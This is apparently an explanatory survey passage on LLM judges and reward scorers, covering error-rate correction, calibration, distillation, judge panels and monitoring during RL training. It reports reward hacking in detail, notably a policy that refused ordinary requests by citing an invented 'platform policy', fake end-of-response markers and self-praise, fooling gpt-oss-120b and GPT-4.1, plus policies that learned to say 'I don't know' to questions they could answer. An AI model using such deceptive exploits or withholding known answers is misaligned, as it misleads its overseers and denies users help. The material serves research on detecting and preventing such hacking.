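Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends that papers report a corrected rate alongside the raw one, as well as the judge's precision and recall (another name for TPR) on a human-labelled sample of the same data. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are truly good or, for the judges Gao studied, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful.

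Gao suggests multiplying the raw rate by the precision, which removes the false positives but does not restore the outputs the judge missed. If a judge flags 10% of responses with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30, this correction gives 9%, while the true rate is $0.10 \times 0.90 / 0.30 = 30\%$. Gao acknowledges that a precision correction does not fix low recall. Also dividing by recall fixes this, and gives the same answer as the formula for $q$ when all the rates come from the same slice.

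### Reusing a calibration for another system

Developers may want to measure a scorer's error rates once and reuse them across systems, because labelling a separate slice for each one costs more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested such reuse on multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote out their reasoning. A judge read the reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. The answer key supplied the true labels.

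On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. But the judge, Mistral Large, accepted 99% of Qwen's good responses and only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points lower than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma fell 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49), which more than doubled the error in the estimated gap.

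The algebra explains this. If two systems share the same error rates, the FPR terms cancel and the corrected difference is

$$q_B - q_A = \frac{p_B - p_A}{J}.$$

A shared calibration with a positive $J$ below 1 therefore enlarges the raw difference and cannot reverse it. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting each system's $J$ and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is good evidence against sharing a calibration, but the lack of one doesn't show that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, for example, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind a model that was almost equally accurate, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

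### Correcting graded scores

Many scorers give a grade instead of a verdict. *Isotonic regression* corrects these grades using the whole scale, whereas turning them into verdicts with a cutoff would discard information. It finds the corrected grades that minimize squared error against the teacher's grades, under the condition that a higher grade from the cheap scorer never gets a lower corrected grade.

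The table shows an invented example with 100 labelled outputs.

| Cheap score | Outputs in the slice | Teacher's average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 30 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 20 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 20 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

On average, the teacher gave lower ratings to outputs the cheap scorer rated 7 than to those it rated 6. This breaks the ordering condition, so the method pools the two groups and gives both their joint average, $(30 \times 5.0 + 20 \times 4.0)/50 = 4.6$. The other averages already rise with the raw score, so they stay the same. On this slice, the raw scores average 6.70 and the corrected scores average 4.94, which equals the teacher's average. The corrected and teacher averages always match on the slice used for fitting.

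The corrected score stays flat above the highest labelled score. If no output in the labelled slice has a 10, a later output with a 10 gets a corrected score of 7.4, regardless of its quality.

The correction can also use other properties of an output, called *covariates*. Response length is a common choice because LLM judges often overrate long answers. The developer first predicts the teacher's score from the cheap score and the length, then applies isotonic regression to the ranking of those predictions. Two outputs with the same cheap score but different lengths can then get different corrected scores.

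### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested this approach on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. It compared five systems: Llama 3.3 70B; the same model with a different random seed; the same model with a different system prompt; the larger Llama 3.1 405B; and a version of the 70B model that deliberately gave confusing, unhelpful responses. The cheap scorer was GPT-4.1-nano, and the teacher was GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much.

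Both models scored every response. Landesberg and Narayan then hid most of GPT-5's scores, estimated each system's average from the rest, and compared the estimates with the averages of all GPT-5's scores. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of sample size and share of labels.

Calibration reduced the typical error in a system's average from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. It improved the rankings less. The raw scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, isotonic regression 91.8%, and the version with response length 94.4%. When all the prompts were used and only 5% of them had labels, the accuracy was 99%. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad system, which should be easy to rank. If the version with response length always got those four right, its accuracy on the other six was about 91%.

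Scoring everything with GPT-5 would have cost $55. The calibrated method cost $4.05, making it about 14 times cheaper. The cheap scores cost $3.50, and labels on one system cost $0.55. This excludes the cost of checking whether the calibration also holds for the other four systems. At the same prices, 200 labels for each of them would add $1.76, making the method about 9 times cheaper instead of 14.

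The method also has to account for uncertainty in the fitted relation. Landesberg and Narayan estimate a system's average as

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(t_j - f_{-j}(s_j)\right).$$

Here $s$ is the cheap score, $t$ the teacher's score and $f$ the fitted relation. $f_{-j}$ is the same relation fitted without the group of labels that includes $j$, so the second sum measures errors on outputs not used in the fit. The interval comes from 2,000 repetitions of resampling the prompts with replacement, refitting $f$ and recalculating the estimate.

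In Landesberg and Narayan's tests, these 95% intervals contained the true average 93% to 99% of the time. Intervals computed as if $f$ were exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time, and intervals around the raw averages never contained it. When only 5% of outputs had labels, uncertainty about $f$ accounted for more than half of the total variance. They suggest collecting more labels in that case, and scoring more outputs when uncertainty about $f$ accounts for less than 20% of the variance.

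Landesberg and Narayan test whether a calibration fitted on one system holds for another by labeling a sample of the other system's outputs, usually 50 to 200, and averaging $t - f(s)$. If the calibration holds, this average should be close to zero. The calibration fitted on the first Llama system passed this test for the other three ordinary systems but failed for the unhelpful one, whose average $t$ it overestimated by 0.31. They recommend reporting no average for such a system unless the developer recalibrates with labels from it. In a separate test on programming tasks, the calibration failed when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code.

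The test checks only the average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. It can also miss a rare exploit. Suppose 2% of a system's outputs get a 9 but should get a 1. This changes the average by only 0.16 points, and a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Checking the errors separately at each level of the cheap score would reveal more but requires more labels.

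Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the pass/fail formula on human preferences between pairs of answers. Their method had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the formula. But the formula did better when the share of good outputs in the slice differed from the share in the data it was meant to correct. When 30% of outputs in the slice and 51% in the data were good, their method was off by 0.14 and the formula by less than 0.01. The formula is useful for an old slice with an unrepresentative mix of outputs, as long as the scorer's error rates haven't changed.

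### Why an exploit still pays

All these methods correct averages. Training needs a correct reward for each output, and a correction based on the score alone cannot provide one.

Suppose that 80% of the outputs with a score of 9 deserve it, and the other 20% are exploits that deserve a 1. Isotonic regression gives them all $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 7.4$. Among 100 such outputs, the 80 good ones each get 1.6 points too little and the 20 exploits each get 6.4 points too much. Each group's errors total 128 points, so the average reward is correct even though every individual reward is wrong.

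In the table above, an honest output with a cheap score of 8 gets 6.5, so the policy still gets a higher reward for the exploit. If exploits became so common that the teacher's average label for outputs with a 9 fell below its average for those with an 8, isotonic regression would pool the two groups. The exploit would then tie with the honest output but could never rank below it. A correction without the ordering condition could lower the 9s further, but it would lower the honest 9s by the same amount.

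Correcting each verdict from a pass/fail scorer has no effect on the training method described earlier. With TPR = 0.95 and FPR = 0.10, the formula turns a reward of 1 into 1.06 and a reward of 0 into −0.12. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels this change, so one exploit in a group of eight wrong responses still gets $a = +2.65$.

The same problem affects *best-of-N* selection, in which a system writes $N$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, proves that a strictly increasing correction never changes which response wins, except possibly when there is a tie. Landesberg also reports that, on 5,000 prompts, a GPT-5 judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the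 overall agreement came from some prompts getting better responses than others, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to one prompt. Selecting the response the judge scored highest out of four achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

Selection also depends on a small part of the scale. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with $N = 64$, about half of the winning responses come from the top 1% of scores. A random sample of 250 outputs contains only about two or three from that range. Developers who select or train on high scores should therefore have the teacher label extra outputs near the top. They can keep the overall average correct by weighting each label by the inverse of the probability that its output was chosen for labeling.

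Gui and colleagues use such labels to set a limit on $N$. In one test, they had a reward model score answers to mathematics problems without access to the questions. Accuracy peaked at $N = 4$ and was six points lower at $N = 256$, so a limit of 4 would have avoided the loss. In their tests on public data, such declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. A limit on $N$ reduces the chance of selecting an exploit, but the scorer still gives the exploit a high score.

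When an exploit and an honest answer get the same score from the scorer, a correction needs other information to rank the exploit lower. Length helps only if the exploits are unusually long or short. Across five judges, Landesberg found that adding length to the calibration increased the gain from best-of-four selection by 2.6% on average, but the judges then matched the reference less often on which of two responses was better. A more specific covariate could work well. If every exploit had an invented "Key context" section, as many of the responses in Su's experiment did, the correction could give those outputs a 1 and leave the others at 9, but the developer would have to know about the section first. Otherwise, the teacher has to score every output, or the developer has to retrain the scorer on the teacher's labels so that it learns the difference from the text.

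## Training a scorer to imitate its teacher

A developer who needs the right score for each output, not just the right average, can train the scorer on the teacher's labels, a method called *distillation*. The teacher grades a large set of responses once, and a smaller model learns to predict those grades. The smaller model then does all later scoring with less compute. Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM-7B mostly this way, on responses that a larger judge had labelled.

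In the simplest version, the scorer learns only the teacher's grades. If the teacher is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the scorer can also learn to reproduce that reasoning. It then writes similar reasoning before every grade, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed a rubric grader that used little enough compute to run throughout training, so they trained Qwen3-8B on Qwen3-32B's criterion-by-criterion judgments of responses. Their dataset already recorded which of two responses was better, and they discarded the teacher's judgments that contradicted this record. The small model's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 93.2%. Such a filter keeps out some of the teacher's mistakes, but only those about ordinary responses, because a dataset like this one probably contains few exploits.

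After this first stage, the developer can continue with reinforcement learning. The scorer grades the same response several times and earns a reward for each grade according to its distance from the teacher's. If $s$ is the teacher's grade, $\hat{s}$ the scorer's, and the scale runs from $l$ to $u$, a common form of the reward is

$$r(s,\hat{s}) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \hat{s} \text{ is not a valid grade} \\ 1 - \dfrac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{(u-l)^2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

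On a scale from 0 to 9, the divisor is 81. If the teacher gives a response an 8, the scorer's reward is 1 for an 8, 0.99 for a 7, 0.89 for a 5 and 0.21 for a 0. Because the formula squares the difference between the two grades, answering 5 gives the highest average reward when the teacher is equally likely to give a 2 or an 8. The reward measures only agreement with the teacher, so if the teacher gives an exploit a 9, the scorer also gets the highest reward by giving it a 9.

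### Similar agreement, different policies

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to compare scorers by the policies trained with them. The team, from Meta and Yale, is separate from the one behind HARVE. The teacher, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, graded about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The scorers were Qwen3 models. Those that learned only the teacher's grades had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and those that also learned its reasoning had up to 8 billion.

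The scorers then supplied the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, the teacher graded the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. A response therefore counts as good in this experiment if gpt-oss-120b rates it highly, even if a person would disagree.

Distillation improved agreement on a fixed test of 738 responses. For Qwen3-14B grading without reasoning, Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) rose from 0.42 to 0.88. Yet every policy trained with a grades-only scorer ended in reward hacking. Most of these policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their scorer, while the teacher's scores for them fell. Policies trained with the 4B and 8B scorers that had learned the teacher's reasoning also got close to 9 from their scorers, but the teacher's scores for them rose too.

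| Scorer | What it learned from | Agreement with the teacher | Outcome for the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Grades only | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B | Grades, with a teacher-written rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 4B | The reward above, without the teacher's reasoning | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| 8B | The reward above, without the teacher's reasoning | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
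| 8B | Short teacher reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 0.799 | Reward hacking |
| 8B | Medium teacher reasoning (200 tokens) | 0.860 | Better, but on average below long reasoning |
| 8B | Long teacher reasoning (982 tokens) | 0.893 | High scores from the teacher |
| 4B | Long teacher reasoning | 0.859 | High scores from the teacher |

Agreement with the teacher on the fixed test was a poor predictor of training results. The scorer with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, while the 4B scorer in the last row produced policies that the teacher rated highly, even though it agreed with the teacher less than either 14B scorer did. The test used ordinary responses, which a policy soon stops writing during training.

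Liu and colleagues also tried to stop policies from hacking the grades-only scorers. A larger scorer delayed the hacking and let the policy reach a higher peak first, but did not prevent it. The teacher-written rubrics raised agreement but did not prevent the hacking either. With the 14B scorer and the Llama policy, they also tried a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. They tested four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and the policy hacked the scorer at all of them.

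Reasoning alone was not enough either. The two scorers that skipped distillation reasoned before grading, but they had not learned to reason like the teacher, and policies still hacked them. An unmodified Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge, soon gave its policies higher scores, while the teacher's scores for them rose only modestly. Size also mattered. Policies trained with a 1.7B scorer that had learned the teacher's reasoning got worse over time, although more slowly than those trained with a grades-only scorer of the same size.

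The comparison by length is harder to interpret because the short scorer had less data as well as shorter reasoning. For the short and medium versions, the team kept only the examples on which the teacher gave the same grade as it did after long reasoning, which left 125,000 examples for the short version.

### The refusal that scored 9

The teacher's scores for the successful policies rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. When the researchers read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B scorer, they found it had stopped answering the prompts.

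One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that a "platform policy" forbade it to write any text. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and the text of the invented rule, which banned 350-word essays and advice about habits. In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the ban as real and found nothing adversarial in the output, and it gave the response a 9. The researchers inspected 100 of this policy's outputs and saw the same strategy throughout.

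Earlier trials had produced such tricks, so the teacher's instructions already warned against them. The instructions marked where the response began and ended, and told the teacher to treat any text crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers then changed the instructions' format, content and structure and added rules aimed at this particular pattern, but the exploit still worked.

It also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which was used to run Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares each response with one from a reference system. On the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 85.6% of comparisons, or 89.6% after the benchmark's correction for style. That placed the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model that refuses to write, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder, mostly technical prompts. The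 two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the Llama policy with an 8B reasoning scorer that compares two responses instead of grading one. This policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It used different tricks, writing fake end-of-file markers and adding requirements that the user had never stated but that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's and penalized the other response for missing them.

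GPT-4.1 is only a weakly independent check, since OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b. Testing Gemini 2.5, which the benchmark also offers as a judge, would have shown more about how widely the exploit works. All these judges date from 2025, and newer ones may reject an invented policy, much as newer judges reject the old near-empty responses.

### Copied loopholes

The policy learned its exploit from a 4B scorer and never received a score from the scorer's teacher, gpt-oss-120b, during training, yet the exploit also worked on the teacher. One explanation is that distillation passed the loophole to the scorer along with the teacher's way of reasoning. Another is that both models had the loophole from the start, and distillation removed the scorer's easier loopholes, leaving this one for the policy to find. GPT-4.1 was also vulnerable, which fits the second explanation slightly better because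 nobody had trained GPT-4.1 to imitate gpt-oss-120b. Running the same refusals through an undistilled Qwen3 judge would help decide between the two explanations.

Under either explanation, as a scorer gets closer to its teacher, a growing share of the exploits that still fool the scorer also fool the teacher, which makes them harder to notice. Developers can detect hacking of a grades-only scorer because the teacher's scores fall, but with a faithful copy both scores rise together, and here the researchers discovered the problem only by reading the outputs.

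A scorer need not inherit every loophole in its teacher. Master-RM-7B, for example, rejects nearly all the near-empty responses that fooled the larger judge, partly because Zhao and colleagues labelled their truncated solutions by rule rather than by the teacher's judgment. Developers can do the same for any loophole that fuzzing reveals in the teacher, if they fuzz it before distillation and get the correct labels from another source.

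A distilled scorer could help with that fuzzing by standing in for a teacher that takes too much compute to attack directly. Fuzzing through ordinary policy training takes a lot of compute, however. A full run with a reasoning scorer used 64 A100s for about 120 hours, or some 7,700 A100-hours, compared with 192 A100-hours for one of Adv-RM's purpose-built attackers.

The way a developer collects the teacher's outputs can also harm the student. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, define *teacher hacking* as a student model moving closer to its teacher while moving further from the truth. To measure this, they treated a 3-billion-parameter "oracle" model as the truth, then trained a smaller teacher on the oracle's outputs and a student on the teacher's. In one test, the student learned to summarize news articles by going through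 the same fixed set of teacher outputs 50 times. Its distance from the teacher kept shrinking, but its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this, because both distances were measured on new prompts, where an overfitted student would also have stopped getting closer to the teacher.

Teacher hacking did not appear when the teacher or the student generated fresh outputs for every pass, or when training lasted only one to three passes. For a fixed number of outputs, many prompts with one response each gave better results than fewer prompts with several responses. With fresh outputs, plotting the student's distance from the teacher against training time on logarithmic scales gave a straight line. Teacher hacking coincided with a departure from that line, which a developer can watch for without knowing the ground truth.

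Tiapkin and colleagues worked with small, old models that wrote text instead of grading it, so their numbers may not apply to scorers. Their advice is easy to follow, but it would not have prevented the invented policy, because the Meta and Yale team made at most three passes in the imitation stage. Fresh and varied data presumably keep a student from learning the quirks of one sample. They do not correct the teacher's systematic errors, which a perfect copy would reproduce.

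### Whether a different teacher helps

Replacing a teacher that has a loophole with another model, even a stronger one from another company, works only if the new teacher makes different mistakes. Strong models make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but in the first set accuracy mattered more. A shared company added about 2 percentage points to agreement, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often.

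These shared errors distort grading. Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had given the same one. They often overrated models from their own company most.

These figures measure errors on exam questions rather than loopholes, so they do not show how often an exploit will transfer from one judge to another. The evidence on exploits is mixed. Adv-RM's attacks hardly transferred between reward models, whereas the invented policy worked on two judges that graded differently.

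*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives more direct evidence on the choice of judge. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school arithmetic, with judges that were not given reference answers. The "fooled fraction" measures how far a judge's false-positive rate has risen from its starting value toward 100%. The next table shows this fraction for the 0.5B policy late in training.

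| Judge | Fooled fraction | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 98% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 85% | 89% |

Within the Qwen family, a larger judge was much harder to fool. But the 7B OLMo judge did no better than the 3B Qwen judge, so a change of family can cancel the benefit of size. The best judge came from the policy's own family, which suggests that a shared family is not always a handicap. Across all 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that separated right from wrong answers better before training tended to have lower fooled fractions (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14). A developer can therefore use a set of labelled responses to get some idea, before any training, of how hard a candidate teacher is to fool.

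A stronger judge can also prevent the opposite error, in which a policy learns to withhold good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained policies to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. With a strict acceptance threshold, a 9B judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions it had never seen, the Llama policy then said "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before training. It still knew most of these, and gave the right capital for 94% of them when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

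The policy was also more extreme than its judges. Across four judges, it refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge would have accepted. A slight bias that a scorer copies from its teacher could therefore become a firm rule in the policy, although Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers.

The Llama policy lost none of these capitals when the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, or when the 9B judge saw the reference answers. The second result is more useful to a developer who already has the strongest available teacher, because it shows that extra information can make up for a weaker model.

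### What a panel adds

A panel of judges can be a safer teacher than a single judge, because an exploit has to fool most of its members, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of bad responses and their errors are independent, a majority accepts only 2.8%. If all three are wrong about the same responses, the majority still accepts 10%, and the two extra judges add cost without catching any more bad responses.

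Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, judged whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

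$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With $k = 9$ and $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, the panel was worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above $1/0.391 = 2.6$.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Errors were correlated about as strongly between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by accuracy hardly helped.

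Some of these errors are debatable because the items come from a collection chosen to study human disagreement. But the correlation was just as high (0.44) on RewardBench, where the right answers are clearer.

The best single judge matched the panel on the first dataset and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on three others. Kohli treats this as evidence against panels, and it is for a developer who knows which judge is best, but finding that out takes labelled data. On the first dataset, the judges' individual accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%, so the panel did as well as the best judge without anyone having to identify it. A panel therefore helps protect a developer without labelled data from choosing a poor teacher.

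A panel of judges gives less protection when it supplies the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on arithmetic problems using the average verdict of four models, including the policy itself. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The reward averaged the logarithms of the models' probabilities of "Yes", so a single judge that was almost certain of "No" could lower it sharply. All four models must therefore have given the rewarded wrong answers some appreciable probability of "Yes". These were small models, and with a stronger panel accuracy might have taken longer to fall.

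A panel can also reject correct answers. In the experiment with former-state capitals, a majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers. The judges came from different laboratories but tended to reject the same answers. The two policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had previously been able to name.

The overlap between judges' errors therefore matters more than the number of judges, and a developer can measure it. The most relevant test set combines the exploits that fuzzing has already produced with good answers that the current scorer rejects. Two judges that fail on different items in that set make a better panel than nine that fail on the same ones. A distilled scorer should not count as an independent check on its own teacher. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models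 can agree because one has inherited the other's habits, even when a user has access only to their outputs.

A panel is probably most useful for checking a scorer that it did not train. The policy gets no reward for fooling such a panel, but the Llama policy got no reward for fooling gpt-oss-120b either, and it learned to do so by training against the scorer that imitated it. The panel should therefore exclude the scorer's teacher and include a source of information that the teacher lacked, such as a reference answer or a person who reads the outputs.

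## Comparing scorer and teacher while a model is being trained

A check before training measures a scorer's errors on outputs that the policy will soon stop producing. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge, working without reference answers, whose false-positive rate was 32% on answers from weaker models and 83% on answers from stronger ones. This happened outside training, where the models were not rewarded for fooling the judge. Training can raise the rate further. When Egashira and colleagues trained policies against a checker that accepted answers near the true one, the checker's false-positive rate approached 100%.

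Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. That is enough to report the results honestly, but a developer who wants to rescue a run that is going wrong also needs measurements during training.

### The monitoring procedure

1. Before training, set aside a fixed group of prompts that the policy will not train on.
2. At regular intervals, save a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, and have it answer those prompts.
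3. Run the training scorer and the teacher on the same answers.
4. Compare how the two average scores change over time, and read some of the answers on which the scorer and teacher disagree.
5. Stop training or repair the scorer when a rule chosen in advance says so.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026; a different team from RubricArmor's) followed the first four steps with a medical policy built from Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini graded the policy's answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the teacher, graded them every 20 training steps. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, the teacher's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the teacher's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

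The size of the gap between two judges' scores means little, because one judge may be stricter. Yang and colleagues instead checked whether the two scores moved in opposite directions, which a constant difference in strictness cannot cause. This could still happen if the teacher's errors change as the policy changes, so they also read the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists. Reading the answers is also the main protection when a policy's output deceives the teacher, as the invented content rules did.

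### Deciding when to stop

One low score from the teacher may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that ends a training run after scores on a separate evaluation fall several times in a row, and keeps the best checkpoint. So far its developers have tested the savings from stopping early only in simulation.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a more specific rule in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They planted known biases in a judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words. They defined the start of hacking as the first step where two smoothed measures both passed a threshold. One measure was the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the other was the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds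 and took the step that came up most often. A developer could apply the same rule with a teacher's score in place of the clean one, but only for a feature they already suspected.

Hacking began in six of their eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. In five of the six, the planted feature became at least 40% more common within the next 100 steps, so checks every few hundred steps would often come too late. Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for the start of hacking in the training logs, without access to the clean scores. It was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs, probably because a fluent answer with a slogan in it looks suspicious only when compared with earlier answers without one. All six runs contained hacking, so this result does not measure false alarms.

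Developers could let the teacher supply some of the rewards and keep training, but they may need it often. In Gupta and Joshi's arithmetic experiments, with a perfect checker on every tenth step, training was delayed rather than permanently stalled, but preventing a collapse took the perfect checker on every second step. Using a teacher that often would be expensive. Yang and colleagues instead leave out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion counts toward the reward every time. With about half the criteria left out, the teacher's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric, so the run still needs monitoring.

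### A weak and a strong judge under the same panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of training with a weak and a strong judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, each policy answered 300 test questions, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers. The panel used the same rubrics and instructions as the training judge, so any difference between their grades came from how they applied the rubrics.

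Such a panel is affordable because it grades few answers. In the medical runs, the training judge graded about a million answers (five passes through 12,519 questions, with 16 answers each), while each panel member graded about 6,000. If the teacher costs 20 times as much per answer, roughly the price ratio in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, one teacher adds about 12% to the cost of grading and a panel of three adds about 36%.

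Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. Their *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge marks the criterion as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say the criterion is not met, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all the test questions. An invented rubric with four criteria shows how the rate works.

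| Weight | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, now | Panel members who reject it now | Newly credited? | Counted as exploitation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not met | met | 0 of 3 | yes | no |
| 3 | not met | met | 3 of 3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | not met | met | 2 of 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | met | met | 3 of 3 | no | no |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 3, so the rate is 0.30. If two rejections were enough, it would be 0.50. The last criterion was also misjudged, but that error is an old one, so it does not affect the rate.

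| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, most of the late improvement in both fields was therefore false. This was hard to predict from agreement before training. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10.3% of all criteria on the untrained model's answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

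The rate can rise even if the policy is not finding exploits faster. The policy writes new answers at each checkpoint, so some criteria switch between "met" and "not met" by chance. Once real progress slows, these chance changes make up more of the new credits, and an unreliable judge gets many of them wrong. The average scores help separate the two explanations. GPT-4o-mini's average score kept rising while the panel's levelled off, so the false credits were accumulating, not just appearing and disappearing by chance.

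The exploitation rates under the strong judge may be too high. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 pass/fail labels per field, using a different set of questions and answers. On a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, about the same as the panel members checking it, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected were probably correct. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, but the gap is smaller than the exploitation rates might suggest.

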